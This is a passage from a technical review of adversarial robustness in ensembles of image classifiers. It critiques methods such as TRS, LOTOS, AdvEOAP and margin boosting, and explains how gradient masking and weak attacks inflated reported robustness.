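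Trained networks would not meet the assumption about $\ell_{\min}$ either. The theorem takes the minimum loss over every image, and real photographs of dogs have a loss near zero for the label "dog". The untargeted version considers only wrong labels, but if a member gives a wrong class 90% confidence on even one image, that lowers $\ell_{\min}$ to 0.11. Like Theorem 1, the bounds are of little use as practical certificates.

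An appendix to the paper gives another theorem, for two-class problems, that does not involve gradients. If both members have an error rate of at most η, and the attack changes the probability of any event by at most ρ, then an attack that fails against one member with probability α fails against the other with probability at most α + 2η + ρ. The paper cites this as a reason to expect transfer between accurate classifiers, but the bound is never below 1 if the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. The probability that the first member gets the image wrong is then at most η on clean images and at least 1 − α on attacked ones, so ρ is at least 1 − α − η and the bound is at least 1 + η.

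### The TRS penalty

TRS stands for Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble. For each pair of members, the method adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

$$\lambda_a\,|c_{FG}| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_G\|_2\right)$$

The first term is the absolute cosine between the pair's loss gradients at the training image. The second term penalises the lengths of the two gradients at a point near the image, found by using six steps of PGD to maximise their total length. The search radius δ grows steadily during training.

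The second term does not measure smoothness directly. A steep linear member has long gradients but a β of 0, while the zigzag members have gradients that are 1.41 long everywhere but change direction abruptly. *TRS* argues that short gradients imply small weights, which also limit how fast a network's gradient can change. The search may also matter because the loss usually climbs steeply near a decision boundary. A boundary within δ of the image is therefore likely to produce a large penalty, which training can reduce by moving the boundary away. In that respect the term resembles adversarial training, though it penalises the slope of the loss instead of its value.

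The search makes TRS slow to train. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 1,292 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 139 for GAL and 350 for DVERGE. At that rate, the 200 passes that the paper used for CIFAR-10 take about 72 hours with TRS, 8 with GAL and 19 with DVERGE.

### White-box results on CIFAR-10

The paper tested ensembles of ResNet-20 members against FGSM and 50-step PGD. Its comparison includes ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, which trains members to spread their remaining confidence over different wrong classes. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was as follows:

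| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty alone | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty and gradient length at the image only | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The row for the cosine penalty alone suggests gradient masking. PGD found an adversarial example within 0.01 of every image, so every image also had one within FGSM's larger budget of 0.02. FGSM still missed on 56.1% of the images, so the gradient at the original image often pointed away from existing adversarial examples.

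A single-step attack is weaker than a fifty-step one on almost any network, so the gap alone proves little. Two of the paper's other ensembles, trained by boosting without the cosine penalty, scored 28.2% and 30.4% under the same FGSM attack and about 2% under PGD at ε = 0.01. With the penalty, accuracy was nearly twice as high under FGSM but fell to zero under PGD. One would expect this if training had bent the gradients close to each image, much as the zigzag does, and left the boundaries about where they were. Plots of the boundaries around test images support this reading, since the GAL ensemble's were highly irregular.

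PGD got past this masking without any adaptation, since its random start and later steps take it away from the distorted gradient.

TRS's own results held up better. Raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy at ε = 0.01 only from 50.5% to 50.2%, while ADP's fell from 9.0% to 2.9%. AutoAttack's stronger version of PGD, run with the cross-entropy loss, left TRS with about 49%. But ε = 0.01 is a small budget, and at 0.02 TRS's accuracy drops to 15.1%. Its clean accuracy is also lower than the others', at 86.7% compared with 91.9% for DVERGE and 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, TRS scored 23.0% at ε = 0.01 and 5.3% at 0.02.

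An ablation shows that little of this comes from gradient diversity. Without the cosine term, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 was 13.8%, so the term added 1.3 percentage points. The standard deviation over ten repeats of the attack was 0.3 points, but the paper doesn't report the variation from retraining the ensemble, which could easily be larger. The term helped much more against FGSM, a weaker attack, raising accuracy at ε = 0.04 from 9.3% to 24.9%. On MNIST it did more against PGD, raising accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 80.7% to 85.1%.

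TRS also had the highest accuracy in transfer tests, with 65.8% at ε = 0.03 compared with 49.8% for DVERGE and 39.1% for GAL. However, the substitutes in that test were ordinary ensembles, and DVERGE and GAL had both lost more than half their accuracy when the attacker trained substitutes with the same defence as the target.

### When smaller Lipschitz constants raise transfer

A model's Lipschitz constant, $L$, limits how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. It bounds the length of the gradient, whereas β bounds how fast the gradient changes. A small $L$ makes a single network harder to fool, but *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that the benefit is less straightforward for an ensemble.

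They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-10 and limited the factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The product of these factors bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, at least without batch normalisation, a rescaling step that interferes with the limit. As they lowered the limit, each member withstood direct attacks better, but a larger share of successful attacks on one member also fooled another. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) restates this result as part of the same line of work, so it is not an independent replication.

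Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' theoretical argument does not establish the effect. They prove that if both members' losses are $L$-Lipschitz, the average losses on adversarial examples made against one of them differ by at most $2L\epsilon$ plus the difference on clean images. A smaller $L$ tightens this bound, so the members behave more alike under attack, but that may be because both are right. If $L$ were zero, no perturbation could change either loss and there would be nothing to transfer. They state the implication cautiously and rely on the measurements.

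They also suggest a cause, which is that limiting the layers leaves less room for the parameters to differ. To counteract this, LOTOS penalises layers that respond to the same directions. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices of corresponding layers in two members, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the input directions of length 1 that each stretches most. The penalty for the pair is

$$\max(0, \|Av_B\|_2 - m) + \max(0, \|Bv_A\|_2 - m)$$

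where $m$ is a small stretch that the method tolerates. Training thus weakens each layer's response to the change that most affects its counterpart. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues can extend the penalty to more directions, but using fifteen instead of one lowered transfer by less than a percentage point. The penalty needs no second derivatives. It also works with members of different architectures if one applies it only to the first layer, where every member receives the same image.

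In principle, the idea could do more at that first layer than a cosine penalty. If two members' first layers responded to entirely separate directions, a change of any size confined to one member's directions would not affect the other's output, and the zigzag trick would be impossible. LOTOS falls well short of this because it suppresses only the strongest direction and leaves many others for the members to share.

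In the main tests, 50-step PGD attacked substitute networks and the examples then went to the ensembles. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Ensemble of three | Ordinary | Limited layers | Limited layers with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| DLA (another image classifier) | 26.7 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-18 trained with TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |

The paper's abstract attributes a 6-point increase for ResNet-18 to LOTOS. Limiting the layers accounts for 4.9 of these points and orthogonalisation for 1.1, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. So the ensemble with limited layers was clearly more robust than the ordinary one, even though attacks transferred more easily between its members. Of the 10.7-point increase over TRS, 5.1 points come from the limits and 5.6 from orthogonalisation.

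TRS did no better than ordinary training in this comparison, at 30.8% against 30.3%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not tune its default settings. Their ensemble had a clean accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 86.7% in the original paper, so the TRS penalties probably had little effect on the larger networks.

An experiment with larger ensembles gives stronger support for LOTOS. Under transfer attacks, accuracy was 16.1% for a single ordinary network and 17.0% for an ensemble of nine. With limited layers, the figures were 26.2% and 27.5%. Extra members added almost nothing in either case, so the limits don't explain the lack of improvement. With LOTOS, accuracy rose from 32.2% with three members to 45.1% with nine. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used white-box attacks only to measure transfer between members, so it is unknown how well the ensembles would withstand an attacker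 who differentiates the combined output.

### Reconciling the two findings

The difference between $L$ and β does not fully explain why smoothness appears to reduce transfer in one paper and raise it in the other. The TRS penalty shortens gradients, so in practice it too lowers the Lipschitz constant around the training images.

A more important difference is that TRS always combines this with a cosine penalty. *TRS* reports robust accuracy for an ensemble trained on gradient length alone, but no transfer rates, so it does not show that smoothing by itself reduces transfer. Its theory suggests that smoothing could increase transfer between members that are already aligned, because the lower bound on transfer rises as β falls.

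The zigzag members show how smoothing can raise alignment. Averaging each member over noise much wider than the teeth flattens both boundaries to $v = 0$. Both gradients shorten from 1.41 to 1, so the Lipschitz constants fall, but the cosine rises from 0 to 1 because smoothing removes the only difference between the members. PGD already fooled both members before smoothing, so the higher cosine reflects a similarity that was already there. Real members may also have useful differences that smoothing would destroy and a separate diversity penalty would have to restore.

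The papers also define transfer differently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only images that both members classify correctly and on which the attack has already fooled the first member, then take the share that fools the second as well. *TRS* uses the share of all images on which both members start out right and end up wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 images that both members classify correctly:

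| | Fool member 1 | Fool both | Transfer in *LOTOS* | Transfer in *TRS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| After smoothing | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30% |

Transfer rises by one definition and falls by the other. This could easily happen in practice, because once member 1 is more robust, the attack succeeds mainly on ambiguous images near every member's boundary, which are also the most likely to fool member 2. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose the conditional rate so that the strength of the attack on the first member would not affect the comparison, but that strength still affects which images are counted. For a defender, the share of images on which both members fail matters more than the conditional rate, and the share on which the whole ensemble fails matters more still.

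### Splitting up the ensemble's loss

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, analyse the loss of the whole ensemble. Without an attacker, the squared error of the members' averaged prediction equals their average squared error minus a term for how much their predictions differ. An attacker complicates this because the worst perturbation for the ensemble may not be the worst for any member. Guo and colleagues prove that computing the exact gap between the members' average worst-case loss and the ensemble's worst-case loss is NP-hard, even for two networks, so computer scientists would not expect an efficient method that works in all cases.

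They therefore treat each member as linear within the perturbation budget. Suppose that each member outputs one score $f_j$, that the ensemble's score $\bar{f}$ is their average, and that the correct value is $y$. The worst perturbation then increases a member's error by ε times the length of its gradient, so its worst-case squared loss is $(|f_j-y|+\epsilon\|\nabla f_j\|_q)^2$. As before, $q$ depends on the attacker's norm. Expanding the square for the members and for their average gives three amounts by which the ensemble's loss falls below the members' average loss:

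- Prediction diversity is the average of $(f_j-\bar{f})^2$.
- Gradient diversity is $\epsilon^2$ times the average of $\|\nabla f_j\|_q^2-\|\nabla\bar{f}\|_q^2$.
- Cross diversity is $2\epsilon$ times the average of $\|\nabla f_j\|_q|f_j-y|-\|\nabla\bar{f}\|_q|\bar{f}-y|$.

Two members with perpendicular gradients of length 1 and the same error of 0.3 each have a worst-case loss of 0.64 under an L2 budget of 0.5. Their average has a worst-case loss of 0.43. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.125 of the difference and cross diversity for 0.088, while prediction diversity is zero because the members' predictions agree. Cross diversity can therefore come from the gradients' directions alone.

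The split also shows that an ensemble's worst-case loss depends on more than the cosine between its members' gradients and their average worst-case loss. Guo and colleagues construct two pairs of members that match on both, yet one ensemble has a worst-case loss of 8 and the other about 7.2. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* concludes that gradient diversity alone is not enough to describe an ensemble's diversity. Their CIFAR-10 experiment is weaker evidence for this. The ensemble's loss fell as they added members while the average cosine stayed nearly constant, but the linear radius also predicts an improvement with more members at a fixed cosine.

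More diversity doesn't always help either. Adding a vector to one member's gradient and subtracting it from another's leaves the average gradient unchanged. If this lengthens the members' gradients, the diversity terms grow, but the members' worst-case losses grow by exactly as much, and the ensemble's loss stays the same. The linear approximation also leaves out the curvature that made the zigzag members look diverse.

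Guo and colleagues derive a similar split for two-class cross-entropy, with only two terms, gradient diversity and cross diversity. In this split, cross diversity compares the ensemble's prediction on its own worst perturbation with each member's prediction on that member's worst perturbation.

### AdvEOAP

Guo and colleagues designed their training method, AdvEOAP, to increase both kinds of diversity. PGD makes adversarial examples against each member separately, and each member trains on its own. A further term rewards members for spreading their confidence over different wrong classes on those examples. If PGD pushes one member from "cat" towards "dog", it should push another towards "deer". Three members could each give "cat" 0.35 and a different wrong class 0.55, and the averaged prediction would still be "cat" even though every member was wrong.

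The method extends ADP, which applies a similar term to clean images. But the three errors come from three different perturbations, while an attacker has to use the same perturbation on all members. The extra term never tests a single perturbation that pushes them all towards "dog", which is what an attacker would look for.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used eight ResNet-20 members and ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget. AdvADP is ADP combined with adversarial training. The last column of this table gives the lowest accuracy under five further attacks, which either average gradients over random transformations or replace gradients that may be masked. All figures are percentages:

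| Method | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Lowest of five further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | 55.7 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| AdvADP | 55.5 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| TRS | 39.4 | 37.5 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| DVERGE | 28.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| GAL | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AdvEOAP leads AdvADP by 5.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 1.2 under the strongest of the other attacks. The TRS figures are far above those in the original paper, which reported 15.1% at the smaller budget of 0.02. Guo and colleagues used more members. They also list TRS among the methods that use adversarial training, although standard TRS does not, so their TRS ensemble was probably a different defence from the original.

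They also trained AdvEOAP without its diversity term, which leaves an ensemble of adversarially trained members. Under a stronger version of PGD, that ensemble scored 50.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.2% for AdvADP. Adding the diversity term raised the score to 52.0%, a gain of 1.2 points, which is close to the 1.3 points that the cosine penalty added in TRS.

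## Widening confidence margins, and the false robustness it can produce

The diversity terms in TRS and AdvEOAP each added little more than a percentage point of accuracy under PGD. The other quantity in Theorem 1 is the margin, which defenders can widen in three ways. They can penalise high scores for wrong classes during training, as Yang and colleagues do. They can also choose better weights for existing members, or add new members that do well where the current ones do worst.

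A small invented example shows how weights and new members work. The figures are margins on two photographs, and the last column gives the smaller of the two:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Member B | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| A and B, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 43% A and 57% B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Member C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
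| A and C, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Adjusting the weights raises the smaller margin from 0.15 to 0.20, the highest possible with any weighting of A and B. Raising it further requires adding a member such as C, which makes up for A's failure on the second photograph.

Boosting automates this search by building an ensemble one member at a time and training each new member mainly on the examples that the earlier ones handle badly. In the late 1990s, Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund and others proposed that boosted ensembles do well on new data because boosting keeps widening the margins on the training data, even after the ensemble gets every training example right. Some researchers have doubted this explanation. *On the Current State of Research in Explaining Ensemble Performance Using Margins* (2019) cites a work titled "How boosting the margin can also boost classifier complexity".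 The theory also concerns ordinary new data, not inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Margin boosting against an attacker

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, extended the idea to perturbed images. Let $V_y(x)$ be the weighted share of members that vote for class $y$ on image $x$. Their method looks for the members and weights $Q$ that solve

$$\max_{Q}\ \min_{(x,y)}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \min_{y'\ne y}\ \left[V_y(x+\delta)-V_{y'}(x+\delta)\right]$$

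The inner part is the narrowest margin an attacker can find across all training images, perturbations within the budget and wrong classes. If this margin is positive, the ensemble classifies every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker spreads weight over combinations of an image, a wrong class and a perturbation. They prove that the widest-margin ensemble is fully robust on the training images if and only if, for every such weighting, some available classifier picks the correct class more often than the wrong one by at least a fixed amount.

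Margin boosting does not require any single member to be robust. In an example from the proofs, there is one training input, at 0, which the attacker can move by up to 1 in either direction. Each available classifier is right everywhere except on one stretch of length 0.1 within that range, so an attacker can defeat any one of them. But three classifiers with separate stretches form a robust ensemble, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The earlier method in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* requires members that withstand every perturbation on enough of the images, so its guarantee does not cover this case. Margin boosting does need diversity, in the sense that members must fail under different perturbations, but the angles between their gradients do not matter.

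Zhang and colleagues also prove that margin boosting is optimal, meaning that no other boosting framework can guarantee full robustness under a weaker condition. This result is modest because margin boosting already maximises the margin over every possible weighting. If any weighting is fully robust on the training images, the widest margin must be positive.

The algorithm, MRBoost, starts with equal weight on every combination of image, wrong class and perturbation. In each round it adds the classifier that does best on the weighted combinations, then updates the weights to

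$$P(x,y,y',\delta)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\eta\sum_j s_j\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if member $j$ predicts the wrong class $y'$, −1 if it predicts the correct class and 0 if it predicts any other class. The constant η sets how quickly the weight shifts towards the ensemble's mistakes. In the final ensemble, all members have equal votes. If the perturbation budget is zero, MRBoost is the same as AdaBoost except for the choice of η.

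After $T$ rounds, the ensemble's narrowest margin is within

$$\frac{3\,\left|\log\left(nK\,\mathrm{Vol}\right)\right|}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the best possible, where $n$ is the number of training images, $K$ the number of classes and Vol the volume of the set of allowed perturbations. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the numerator is about 25,500. Margins run from −1 to 1, so the bound says nothing until $T$ exceeds about 160 million. It also assumes that each round finds the best classifier available, and it covers only training images.

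### The practical version and its results

MRBoost cannot run on neural networks as it stands, because it counts votes, which have no useful gradient, and tracks weights over infinitely many perturbations. The practical version uses PGD to find one bad perturbation per image, attacking all the members so far together with the one in training. The new member then trains on the perturbed images with a loss that Zhang and colleagues call margin cross-entropy:

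$$\ell(z,y,y') = \mathrm{CE}(z,y)+\mathrm{CE}(-z,y')$$

CE is cross-entropy and $z$ is the vector of raw scores. The first term raises the score for the correct class. The second reverses the sign of every score and uses the wrong class $y'$ as the label, which lowers that class's score.

Penalising only the strongest wrong class matches the definition of the margin most closely, but it worked badly. A single network trained this way reached 68.9% accuracy on clean images and 44.5% under attack, compared with about 82% and 51% for ordinary adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the second term over all wrong classes.

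The paper tests ensembles of five ResNet-18 members using 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The results table does not name the dataset, but its single-network figures are close to the paper's figures for CIFAR-10. RobBoost is the paper's name for the earlier boosting method.

| Model | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First MRBoost member alone | 81.3 | 51.9 |
| Five ResNet-18 networks trained together | 82.6 | 51.7 |
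| One deeper network of similar total size | 82.7 | 52.3 |
| RobBoost, five members | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| MRBoost, five members | 86.2 | 54.4 |

Adding four more members raised MRBoost's accuracy under attack by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by 4.8 points. Its lead over RobBoost was 1.1 points, but it was already 0.95 points ahead with one member, so much of the advantage may come from the new loss. When RobBoost updated its members in the same way as MRBoost, the lead grew from 0.9 to 1.9 points, though that version of RobBoost was weaker.

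The comparison lacks a baseline that takes a plain average of five separately trained robust networks. Without it, one cannot tell whether repairing the worst margins helped more than simply having more members. The best version of MRBoost also started each new member from a copy of the previous one, which is unlikely to produce diverse members.

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on single networks, where their loss raised accuracy for all five adversarial training methods they tried. Four of the gains were between 0.5 and 2.0 points. The fifth method, GAIR, gives some training images more weight than others. Adding the loss raised GAIR's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 59.0% to 61.8%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.0% to 44.2%. Since PGD was the only attack run on the five-member ensembles, the 54.4% could also be too high.

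### When a wide margin means a distant boundary

The decision boundary can be close to the original image even when the margin there is wide, as the earlier temperature example showed. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, a margin of $m$ guarantees that the boundary is at least $m/L$ away. With a margin of 0.6 and an $L$ of 2, the guaranteed distance is 0.3. To increase this distance, training has to raise $m$ by a larger factor than $L$.

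The margin in Zhang and colleagues' objective avoids this problem in two ways. It is the narrowest margin anywhere in the perturbation budget, so a positive value means that the decision boundary lies outside the budget. It is also computed from votes, so a member cannot inflate its vote by being more confident. The practical version loses both protections because it averages raw scores, which can grow without limit, and checks only the perturbations that PGD finds.

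### How confidence hides the gradient

Margins that grow without moving the boundary can also disable an attack. Softmax, the function that converts raw scores into confidences, saturates when one score is far above the rest. With only two classes, cat and dog, and a photograph of a cat, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J = p_{\text{dog}}\nabla_x z_{\text{dog}} - (1-p_{\text{cat}})\nabla_x z_{\text{cat}}$$

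The first term raises the score for dog and the second lowers the score for cat. In exact arithmetic, $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $1-p_{\text{cat}}$ are equal, and they shrink exponentially as the gap between the raw scores grows. Neural networks usually use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds any value within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, and any positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero.

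| Gap between raw scores | Exact factor on both terms | Computed factor for dog | Computed factor for cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 5, the gradient is small but still useful, because FGSM and PGD with an L-infinity budget use only the sign of each entry. At 20, the computer loses half the information in the gradient, the half that directs the attack to lower the score for cat. At 200, the whole gradient is zero, and so is its sign, so PGD leaves the image where it started and the evaluation counts this as a success for the defence.

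The boundary may still be very close. If the gap changes at a rate of 10 for each of the 3,072 input values, moving every value by 0.0065 in the right direction closes a gap of 200. That move is less than two of the 255 colour steps. PGD's random starting point doesn't help, because a random change within a budget of 8/255 would typically shift this gap by only about 10.

Ensembles can easily produce such gaps. If an ensemble adds its members' raw scores instead of averaging them, ten members with a gap of 20 each have a combined gap of 200. An attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the margin loss $z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{cat}}$, whose gradient has no factor that shrinks as the gap grows.

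Tramèr and colleagues found gaps of about this size in a single network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy. Its highest raw score was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's answers, but it reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Saturation therefore explained only part of the apparent robustness. The network compares its internal features with a fixed target vector for each class and picks the class whose vector is closest. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distance to those vectors directly, accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

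### The error-correcting-code ensemble

Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble gets its margin from error-correcting codes, which are used to protect digital messages. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one position of it. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, and another cats, trucks and deer. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' combined output. If every pair of codewords differs in at least four positions, the ensemble can still pick the right class when one member is completely wrong. Because the members learn different tasks, attacks were also supposed to transfer poorly between them.

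Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 is large enough to turn every image into the same grey square, which would limit accuracy to about 10% because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The attack must therefore have been failing. Verma and Swami had instead taken the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

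Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a numerically very unstable sequence of operations in the code. Each member's raw score passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps it to between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. The program then took a logarithm, applied softmax and, for the attack's loss, took another logarithm.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to below 20% and account for most of the total fall, though the researchers do not report their separate effects. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, repeated each attack from five random starting points, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of checking only the last one. This lowered accuracy by about another 15 points, to below 5%, and took up to 4,500 gradient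 steps per image.

These results also undermine later claims based on comparisons with the ensemble. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports white-box accuracy up to 17.4 points higher than Verma and Swami's on CIFAR-10, but a lead over a defence whose score depended on a failing attack is weak evidence of robustness. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) continues this line of work by learning the codes for adversarial defence.

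### Imbalanced gradients

A margin loss can mislead an attacker even without numerical underflow. Its gradient combines a term that raises the score of the strongest wrong class with one that lowers the score of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can fail when these terms point in different directions and the stronger one does not lead to an adversarial example.

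Suppose an image has a single input value, which the attacker can move by up to 2. The raw scores start at 3 for cat and 1 for dog. Moving right lowers cat's score by 1 per unit and dog's by 0.4, which narrows the gap, so the attack goes right. At the limit, cat still leads by 1 to 0.2, and the attack fails. Moving left would have raised cat's score at first, but it soon levels off at 3.5 while dog's climbs to 4. An attack that ignored cat's score and tried only to raise dog's would have gone left and succeeded.

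For its first 20 steps, the margin decomposition attack either raises the score of the strongest wrong class or lowers the score of the correct one, switching between the two at each restart. It then runs 80 steps on the full margin loss, starting from where the first stage ended.

Ma and colleagues tested margin decomposition on 17 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. On six of them, it lowered accuracy by at least two points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The network with the highest accuracy under PGD, 73.1%, fell to 45.1% under margin decomposition and 36.5% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was eight points below that of standard adversarial training. Across all the networks they tested with both, an ensemble of attacks built around margin decomposition came within half a point of AutoAttack. Their work therefore helped more in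 explaining why PGD fails than in lowering the best available estimates of robustness.

They suspected label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the target confidence from the correct class to the others in equal shares. To test this, they trained networks with and without it:

| Training | PGD (%) | Margin decomposition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.9 | 0.0 |
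| Adversarial | 45.3 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.2 | 44.5 |

Label smoothing appeared to add 5.9 points to the adversarially trained network's robustness but added none. It does not widen the confidence margin, so this form of masking can occur without extreme scores. Ma and colleagues argue that it occurs because label smoothing pushes all wrong classes to be equally likely, which flattens their gradients, so the correct class dominates.

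They suggest that the same thing happens in max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which pushes the decision boundary away from each training image. Once the nearest wrong class is further away, the distances to all the wrong classes become similar. Their MMA network's accuracy was 48.0% under PGD and 41.5% under AutoAttack, so even a method designed to increase distances in input space can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples.

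Zhang and colleagues' margin cross-entropy may have this side effect too. Its second term is an average over the wrong classes, and it is smallest when they all have the same low score. Most of the gains in their single networks remained under AutoAttack, which suggests that the effect there was small, but they did not run AutoAttack on their ensembles.

### Attack losses built on the margin

One remedy for saturation is to rescale the scores before computing the loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide all the raw scores by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a constant $t$, so that the gap becomes $t$. While the attack has not yet succeeded, the most useful part of the cross-entropy gradient is then

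$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x(z_2-z_1)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the highest and second-highest scores, $\Delta$ is the original gap and $p$ is the confidence in the top class after rescaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper limit, so its relative effect is smallest when this term is largest. A small $t$ shrinks the first factor and a large $t$ shrinks the second. With two classes the best value is about 1.28, at which a gap of 200 gives a factor of 0.0014 where unscaled cross-entropy gives zero. Their attack recalculates $t$ before every step, because the scores change as the image does.

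The largest effect was on a small CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 79.1% with cross-entropy to 40.1% with the rescaled loss. A plain margin loss also gave 40.1%, so the new theory was not needed to lower this network's accuracy that far. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks in the main L-infinity test, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues attribute such drops to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could explain the smaller drops without any numerical failure.

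Rescaling the loss does not fix imbalanced gradients. An MMA network had 47.1% robust accuracy when attacked with the rescaled loss, but 39.8% in a longer evaluation with several attacks.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, make the attacker minimise the confidence margin itself. Their loss is $p_{\max}-p_y$, the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the correct one, and its gradient is

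$$p_y\nabla_x J_y - p_{\max}\nabla_x J_{\max}$$

where $J_y$ and $J_{\max}$ are the cross-entropy losses for the correct class and the strongest wrong class. While the correct class is well ahead, the attack mostly works to lower it. As the wrong class catches up, the attack puts more effort into raising it.

On 29 of the most robust published models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they report that PGD with their loss gave accuracies 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the same attack with the best of three other losses. Combined with the two stages of margin decomposition, the attack came close to AutoAttack's results in about 3% of the running time. Adding a second attack, which targets nine wrong classes in turn, gave lower accuracies than AutoAttack on all 29 models in a quarter of the time, though the difference was at most 0.15 points.

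Like cross-entropy, the confidence margin has a vanishing gradient when scores saturate. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.0066 when the raw scores differ by 5 and underflows to zero when they differ by 200. Xie and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, so their results do not show how well this loss would work against an ensemble with extreme scores. An attacker would do better to start with a margin between raw scores against such an ensemble.

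The choice of attack loss mattered most for two models that the paper labels "Mixing", which appear to combine several classifiers. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin between raw scores lowered their accuracy under PGD by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on ImageNet. When an image counted as misclassified if any of 17 attacks succeeded, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell a full point below AutoAttack's estimate, compared with less than 0.2 points for each of the other nine CIFAR-10 models.

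## How adaptive attacks defeat diverse ensembles

Extreme scores are only one reason an attack can miss adversarial examples. Diverse ensembles have also passed published tests because the attack stopped too early, targeted the wrong members, or could not get a useful gradient through random choices and complicated combining rules.

### Attacks that stop too early

Tianyu Pang and others proposed ADP, which trains members to spread their remaining confidence over different wrong classes, in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues write the training loss as

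$$L = \sum_m J_m - \alpha H(\bar{f}) - \beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2(u_1,\dots,u_N)$$

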